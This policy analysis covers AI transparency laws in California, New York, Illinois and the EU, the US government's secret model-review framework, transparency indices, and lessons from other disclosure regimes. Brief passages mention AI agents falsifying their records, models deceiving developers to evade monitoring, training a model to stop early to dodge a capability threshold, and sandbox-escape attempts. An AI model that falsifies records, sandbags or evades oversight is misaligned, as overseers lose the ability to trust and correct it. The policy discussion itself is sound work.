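SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. Most of the act's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

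The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

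A large developer must post a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from models its own staff use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators took part.

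A summary can leave out details needed to interpret a result. On one virology test, for example, o3 looked no better than o1 because of the question format, and a report that omitted the format would probably still meet reporting requirements.

Developers send the state two kinds of document in confidence. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which they send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The other is a report of a critical safety incident. The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and both kinds of document are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The legislature's reason was that such information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if it became public.

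An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

Officials did not gain all the information the public lost. The Office of Emergency Services gets only a summary of each assessment. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports, but not to review the summaries or act on them. Developers don't have to send it the unredacted framework either. A California official may therefore know only a little more about a model than someone who has read its system card carefully.

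The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify as deception to be reportable under SB 53. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their records, but it is debatable whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge that. The public could not have obtained any report OpenAI filed. People learned the details because OpenAI and the outside investigators published accounts that SB 53 did not require.

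From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. Few companies meet the act's thresholds, so the office has a reason to be vague, because a detailed description could identify the company involved.

Whistleblowers can also go to officials more safely than to the public. SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among those recipients.

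### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from Morrison Foerster, explains that legislators amended it to follow California's law, SB 53, more closely. Much of the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is identical to SB 53. The main differences concern the role of officials. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, rather than within California's 15 days. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries and can charge large developers for its costs.

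The new office may also consider requiring further publication, including of information about a critical incident after it happens. New York could therefore move some facts from the confidential tier to the public one without passing another law. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services this power.

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). As in California and New York, internal-use summaries and incident reports go to officials. Incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

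Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and that the act regulates auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors get access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's confidentiality requirements. So someone outside government will see the confidential material and have to report publicly on the company's compliance, although the company will choose that person.

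The act takes effect in January 2027, but according to the law firm Clark Hill, the duty to have a safety framework begins in January 2028. The delay should matter little for companies that already publish a framework under California's law.

The European Union gives its officials much more information. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can demand. The documentation covers facts that companies seldom publish, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters and the computing power used in training. The public gets a summary of the training content, such as the one in which Anthropic ticked a box for more than 10 trillion tokens. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have further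 duties, including reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

Most leading developers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a full report on each covered model, but publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

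Under the Californian and New York laws, companies publish a document but may remove parts of it, while under the EU code they give officials a confidential document and may publish a shorter version. European officials should therefore be the best informed of the four, but the European public has a weaker right to the risk assessments than Californians do.

| Law | Developers publish | Officials receive in confidence | Developers may leave out | Check on redactions |
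|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each release | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The developer describes and justifies each redaction as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years |
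| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a detailed framework | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework; transparency report; audit results | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 72 hours | Legislators modelled the act on the other two; it also exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests | From 2028, an independent auditor has access to the developer's materials |
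| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and risk reports where necessary | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the code, the full framework and model reports | Under the code, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office can compare the summary with the full text |

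California and New York require a company to explain its redactions but don't require anyone to read the unredacted original. A company that hid an embarrassing result as a trade secret would probably be caught only if an employee complained or the attorney general investigated, and the five-year retention rule would help then. The AI Office can spot such a redaction much sooner, but the code doesn't oblige it to tell anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed having an evaluator read everything and publish an opinion on the redactions, which would do more for the public than any of the four.

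By November 2026 no penalty under these laws was widely known. New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet. In California and Illinois only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although Californian employees can also sue over retaliation. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office there can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a required statement of its identity and ownership. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began only in August 2026.

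### How CAISI went quiet

No federal law in the United States requires disclosures like these, so Americans have relied on what CAISI, a small testing body, chose to publish. CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. It works through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since it was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In late 2024 it published results from joint tests with UK AISI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones.

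On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their new models for security flaws before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion.

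President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government secrets, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

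The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. Officials can't use this section of the order to create a mandatory licence. They can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell the public anything.

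The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the article, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal also reported that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement.

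All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also described a struggle for control. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over testing, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the article, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the agencies were cooperating closely, but she did not address the instruction.

In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details. The next day, the White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details hours before a meeting to brief companies. Axios then reported that the government would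 not release the framework.

In September a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in a letter to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had previewed the framework only to selected companies, and that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out. Those developers have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose rules they haven't read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

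The AP described CAISI's position in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center, by then called CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

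The evidence that the center stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence for why. The AP reported the halt as fact, and Congress began asking about the reasons in August. The account of who told the center to stop still relies on the Journal's unnamed sources. If those sources were right that the halt was meant to last only while agencies put the order into effect, it lasted longer than intended, because the framework was complete on 1 August and the center was still not publishing in November.

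### Why officials might want secrecy

Security officials have said little publicly about their reasons for secrecy, but one can make a good argument for it from the executive order and from how such tests work.

The NSA knows about software flaws and attack methods that few others know, and a good test of a model's cyber skills would use them. Publishing the test would expose them, and even a detailed score might reveal which kinds of system the model could break into. Keeping the test classified also stops developers from gaming it.

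If the government learns during the review that a model can break into a widely used program, it needs time to warn the people who run that program. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often take a long time to install repairs. Announcing the finding early would push attackers to act before the repairs are installed, and some could break into the program with another model.

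A published threshold might also show foreign governments which abilities American officials worry about, and which they have not thought to test.

Finally, companies take part voluntarily. A company that lends the government an unreleased model risks leaking its plans and getting a bad public score just before a launch. Some companies might refuse if every finding became public, and officials would then know less than they do now.

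These reasons justify keeping the test questions and methods classified, and delaying some findings until the people at risk have made repairs. They don't explain why CAISI stopped reporting on models already on sale, which attackers can test for themselves, or why the rules of the review should be secret. Knowing how long a review may last, for example, wouldn't help anyone break into a hospital's systems. The Homeland Security News Wire opinion article *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should be classified but also objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one.

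The worry that companies would stop cooperating is harder to assess. In June, after CAISI had been publishing for more than a year, OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, so publication had not driven OpenAI away. But CAISI has published few known reports on unreleased American models, and a company might object if such reports became routine.

### The British comparison

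UK AISI faced many of the same risks and kept publishing selected results through 2026. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview gave success counts but omitted the flaws the model had exploited, and OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra included a section on AISI's tests of that model. AISI belongs to a civilian government department, and companies give it early access voluntarily, as they do with CAISI.

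Britain's AISI published results on how well companies' models attacked computer networks, and those companies kept giving it their models. This makes it hard to claim that publishing any such results is too dangerous, or that companies will refuse to cooperate with a body that publishes them.

Some differences between the countries support the security officials' case. The NSA's benchmarks may use more secret knowledge than AISI's tests, and under the order the NSA decides which models are covered. Britain has fewer leading developers, so an unfavourable British report seldom hurts a British company. The AP also puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

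AISI also chooses what to publish, so readers can't tell whether it found something alarming in another model and withheld it, perhaps for good reasons. Its reports are better than no reports, but they don't show how much the British government knows.

AISI mostly tests American models, so Americans still benefit from its work. But if CAISI confirmed or contradicted a British result in 2026, the public would not have heard about it.

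### What the public lost and officials kept

Officials kept most of the access they had before June. CAISI's staff could still test models and pass their findings to other agencies, and the executive order promised the government up to 30 days with the most capable models. An official who learned of a serious flaw could warn the developer or the people at risk without publishing anything. For such warnings, informing officials can replace informing the public, and may work better.

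The public lost independent test results to compare with developers' own. Developers choose their tests and often describe them in too little detail for the results to be compared, whereas CAISI could run the same tests on models from several companies. A business choosing between two models, or an academic who thought the government had tested them badly, now has only the companies' accounts and whatever UK AISI and private evaluators publish. The loss was limited, because CAISI had published only a few reports in a year and could always choose what to leave out.

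People outside government also lost a way to judge its decisions. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy listed what the government did that summer: a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6, and early access for roughly 100 organisations under unpublished criteria. Each decision may have been right. But a customer who lost access to Anthropic's models had no government test result to explain why, and a critic who suspected political favouritism could not confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

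The same secrecy protects officials who approve a model too easily. De Mooy pointed out that companies could advertise that a model had completed the 30-day review, though nobody outside could tell what the review had covered. People who heard only that a model had passed might trust it too much, when they might have been cautious if they had never heard of the review.

Officials who use a confidential test result to protect people can't cite that result to show they did so. Voters and journalists need some facts about the officials' work, and Congress needs more. Test reports can provide some of these facts, as can statistics on how officials conducted the reviews, which would be far less useful to an attacker than the reports.

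### The export-control model

De Mooy proposes publishing facts about the review while keeping the tests classified. She takes the idea from export controls, the rules on which technologies companies may sell abroad. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, but it has kept its assessment methods classified.

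She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She judges the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What De Mooy wants in public | What people outside the briefings knew in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | The NSA director decides, using classified tests of cyber capability |
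| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, with release as the default when it ends, and a fixed list of possible outcomes | Up to 30 days of access before release to other trusted partners |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria for choosing organisations | Roughly 100 organisations had access |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Written reasons, a way out of restriction and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
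| What will the public hear? | Yearly figures on models, durations and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis | The order requires no public report |

Officials could let the release proceed, allow it with conditions, limit it to a certain group, delay it for a set time while they gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named law. They would give written reasons tied to the published standards. If they failed to report as required, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct in an agency), and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. Otherwise, agencies would have little to lose if they stopped reporting.

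The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer can count the bits in a key before making the product, while a developer may learn what a model can do only after training and testing it, and the result depends on the testers' skill. De Mooy therefore suggests publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, and using the classified tests to determine how dangerous the model is.

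Computing power is easy to count before training, and she notes that both the 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ thresholds rely on it. But a company could design a training run to stay just under the limit, and further training that takes little computing power can make a model much more capable. She wants officials to consider computing power alongside other evidence and to update the criteria as the technology changes.

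Publishing the capability trigger could help companies evade it, a problem that doesn't arise with publishing a chip's speed. If the trigger were "completes a 32-step attack on a simulated network", a company could aim for 31 steps, or train the model to stop early. Officials could avoid this by naming the kind of capability, such as attacking a corporate network without human help, and keeping the exact score secret. De Mooy's proposal seems to allow this, since she asks for categories of capability and would leave some technical detail classified.

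How long each review takes is the easiest thing to publish, because it shows whether officials are using the review to hold back a company and reveals nothing about the model. Publishing outcomes is slightly riskier, because attackers would infer that a restricted model was worth stealing. But when the government shut down Anthropic's models for 19 days, every customer noticed, so a public notice explaining why would have given attackers little new information.

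Only a few companies make models this capable, so the yearly figures would be small and readers could often guess which company a figure described. De Mooy would accept this, because she thinks classification should protect technical findings and not the fact that a review took place. But readers could learn from the figures that officials had reviewed eight models and restricted one without learning whether any of the reviews were competent. A congressional committee, an inspector general or someone else with clearance would have to check the tests and publish a verdict on their quality.

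### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of this by law. De Mooy writes that a July report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, raised the question of whether review should be compulsory. The service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. These two views can lead to different decisions about disclosure, since a government usually guards a strategic asset but often warns people about an attack.

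The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, which a member of Congress from each party had released as a discussion draft by July. De Mooy describes it as combining transparency requirements with independent audits and security testing. DLA Piper explains that the federal government would license and oversee private verification organisations, which large developers would hire to audit them. How well this works depends on whether the licensing body tells the public which organisations have done poor work.

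The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Members of both parties would then know about incidents that an administration might prefer to keep secret, and could hold hearings. But they might not be allowed to share the details, and the public would learn of an incident only if they chose to act. None of these proposals, including Anthropic's own draft bill, was known to have become law by late November.

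A federal system could also change what information state officials receive. California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, even if developers then report only to the federal government. New York allows the same substitution, but developers would have to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois must publish a list of federal rules it considers equivalent, and the list can cover audits as well as incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress passed a strict but wholly confidential reporting law, California's Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports, leaving it with little to include in the anonymised summary it must publish each year.

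## Whether disclosure changes companies' conduct and earns trust

Supporters of publication expect companies to do better safety work if they have to describe it in public, and readers to learn from those descriptions how far to trust each company. The longest record for AI companies covers how much they disclose, which comes before either effect.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They choose one flagship model from each company and use 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, to assess what the company has made public. A foundation model is any large general-purpose model, including many that are not frontier models. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests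 of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Each indicator is worth one point. Two researchers score it separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then object or disclose more. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 initial decisions. The average score rose by almost ten points during the company response stage.

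The total shows how many topics a company has covered, not how safe its models are. A company gets one point for publishing terms of use and one point for testing a model for risks and reporting the results at release. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition got the first point, but only four got the second.

| Edition | Companies | Lowest | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
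| October 2023 | 10 | 12 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 33 | 58 | 85 | Every company submitted a report |
| December 2025 | 13 | 14 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six |

In the December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied at 14. The next best were Writer and AI21 Labs, which, like IBM, sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The project's website still listed this edition as the latest in July 2026, and no newer one was known by late November.

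### Why the averages are hard to compare

Some companies probably did become more open in 2024 and less open in 2025, but the averages in the table make both changes look larger than they were.

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 questions, but in 2024 companies could also get credit for information they first published in the reports they wrote for the index. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, calculated that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points higher than in 2023.

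For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and reworked the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Four of the 13 were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and all four scored below average. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that submitted reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because a company can disclose new facts while writing its report and partly because secretive companies are less likely to write one. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may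 explain part of the small fall in its score.

Comparing only the nine companies in both editions removes the effect of changes in which companies were scored. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025, including Mistral (down 37 points), Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14). IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The 2025 questions were harder, however, so the best evidence that companies retreated is the information they stopped publishing.

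### What companies started and stopped disclosing

In 2024 every company disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Six gave new information about how much computing power they used. Writer, for instance, reported that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Some of the improvement came from companies simply saying that they did not use outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about a tool for detecting machine-written text, which it had withdrawn because it wasn't accurate enough.

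Wan and colleagues found that several companies later withheld kinds of information they had once published. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and the energy it used for training, but disclosed neither for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, which it had identified as Microsoft. Meta had said that it trained on 16,000 Nvidia chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described how it detected and banned people who broke its rules, but it wrote much less about this in its card for o3.

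Companies can also publish reports late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. Outsiders can debate this argument because it is specific. Anthropic used the same general statement about proprietary information for 27 indicators, which makes it hard to tell which of those facts would help a rival.

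### Whether public scores change conduct

The index has had some effect on what companies publish. Besides the new facts they released in 2024, it led to more disclosure about how they protect model weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed something about it, partly because the researchers had asked. But the fall in participation suggests that companies feel free to ignore the index when answering is inconvenient.

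Customers may have more influence. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they had taken part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In 2025, companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those selling to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask about them. These findings support the view that markets can produce disclosure, though the business-focused group had only four companies, and one, Amazon, scored 39 out of 100.

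Legal deadlines also seem to prompt companies to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. It also criticised the frameworks for having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. These documents can't show whether the companies behaved differently.

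Face recognition provides better evidence of changed conduct. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a study of errors on darker-skinned women by systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the three companies' systems, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The three companies in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's rate was about 31% and Kairos's about 23%.

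Comparison with the two companies the audit did not cover makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway. The sample was only five companies, though, and IBM and Microsoft may have had other reasons to act. The study also concerns outside testing, not voluntary disclosure, since none of the three audited companies had published the damaging figures themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru could obtain them because anyone with a set of labelled photographs can measure how often such a system is wrong. Few people outside a frontier developer can measure how often its model tries to escape a sandbox during internal use.

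### Counting Chinese releases

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese companies report safety tests. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 specific models (3.6%). Nine (1.1%) had one by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the disclosures for the remaining 13 were presumably too vague to count.

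A disclosure counted only if it gave a specific result for a named model on a subject such as harmful answers, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had trained the model to be safe didn't qualify. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, 741 of the 857 models were made for products and 116 for research, and SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions.

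That last rule greatly lowers the percentage for companies that release many versions. A company that publishes one model in ten sizes and reports thorough tests of only the largest scores 10%, while a company that releases only the largest, with the same report, scores 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies' safety, because companies name and divide their models differently. The count also includes small models that pose little danger and goes back to years when detailed safety reports were uncommon across the industry.

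The count also doesn't show how much testing took place. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the tests identified high risks, but the institute made most of the reported results anonymous. Customers can't use an anonymous result to choose between models, though the developer can still use it to fix its model.

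SemiAnalysis also found that, however versions are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of its dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It noted that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish assessments based on what a model can do.

SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American releases. The nearest comparison is the 2025 transparency index, in which three of nine American companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their flagship model for risks and reported the results at release. Neither of the two Chinese companies had. The index counts companies and covers only one model from each, so its 33% is not comparable with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. A comparable American figure would have to include every small or specialised version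 that Google, Meta and the others have released, many of which would probably fail the same test.

Leading American developers publish more about their most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what OpenAI reported for GPT-5, including tests on the stages of creating a biological threat, virology problems and errors in laboratory work. OpenAI ran the final rounds on the version it released. In the institute's December 2025 grading, none of the eight companies scored above a C and the three Chinese ones got Ds, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The three had no public safety framework. But the reviewers praised China's compulsory incident reporting and content labelling, which grades for published frameworks would not reflect.

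When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fill some of the gaps in its disclosures. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. The model also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

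Researchers have studied compulsory disclosure for much longer in other fields, and restaurant hygiene is the most cited example. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display at the entrance, showing an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few diners saw the results.

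Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles using inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital records. After the cards appeared, inspection scores rose and customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the cards reduced admissions by 20%. They attributed part of this fall to restaurants becoming cleaner, because it was too large for customers' choices alone to explain.

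Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the 20% reduction in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards in any case. Ho and his colleagues applied the same method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

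This leaves the evidence that customers responded but removes the main reason to think that diners became healthier. The rise in inspection scores is weak evidence of better health, because an inspector who knows that an 89 will put a B in the window may add a point. Ho had earlier found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. An AI regulator that published grades might face the same pressure from companies just below a threshold.

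### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

A medical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers choose which one to emphasise after seeing the results, some benefit is likely to turn up by chance. A public registry helps prevent this by making them name the main outcome beforehand. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials that were not registered in advance.

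*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

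Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, their investigators could have presented those results as the main finding. This is fairly strong evidence that the rule changed what researchers claimed, but the study compares two periods without a control group. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, making it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that co-sponsorship by industry didn't explain the trend.

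Registration could also reveal hidden attempts like those on Chatbot Arena. If developers had to register each model version, the test and the scoring rule before they saw results, readers would know how many attempts a developer had made to get a score. A registry could keep the dangerous details of a test sealed until they were safe to publish.

### Which conditions AI meets

Diners responded to restaurant grades, and registration seems to have led researchers to report clinical trials more honestly. Frontier AI has only some of the conditions that helped in those cases.

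| Condition | Restaurant grades | Trial registration | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company controls the measure | County inspectors give the score | The investigators measure, but a registry holds their original plan | Developers choose and run most tests |
| Readers can compare results | Every restaurant gets the same scale | Readers can compare the registered outcome with the published one | Companies use different tests and settings |
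| The standard comes before the result | The county sets the scale in advance | Investigators must name the outcome first | Some frameworks set thresholds, but companies can revise them |
| Readers notice an omission | The window has no card | The registry lists a trial with no results | A missing test usually leaves no trace |
| Readers can act | A diner can eat elsewhere | An editor can reject the paper | Customers can switch, but many people at risk aren't customers |

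The last row is the hardest to change. Diners who ignore a restaurant's C grade mostly risk their own health, so they have a reason to read the card. Many people an AI model could harm never chose it, so disclosure protects them only if someone acts for them, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer that refuses to buy. Legal duties to disclose help with some of the other rows because they can make reports more regular and false claims punishable, but they don't supply a common test.

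### Trust and trustworthiness

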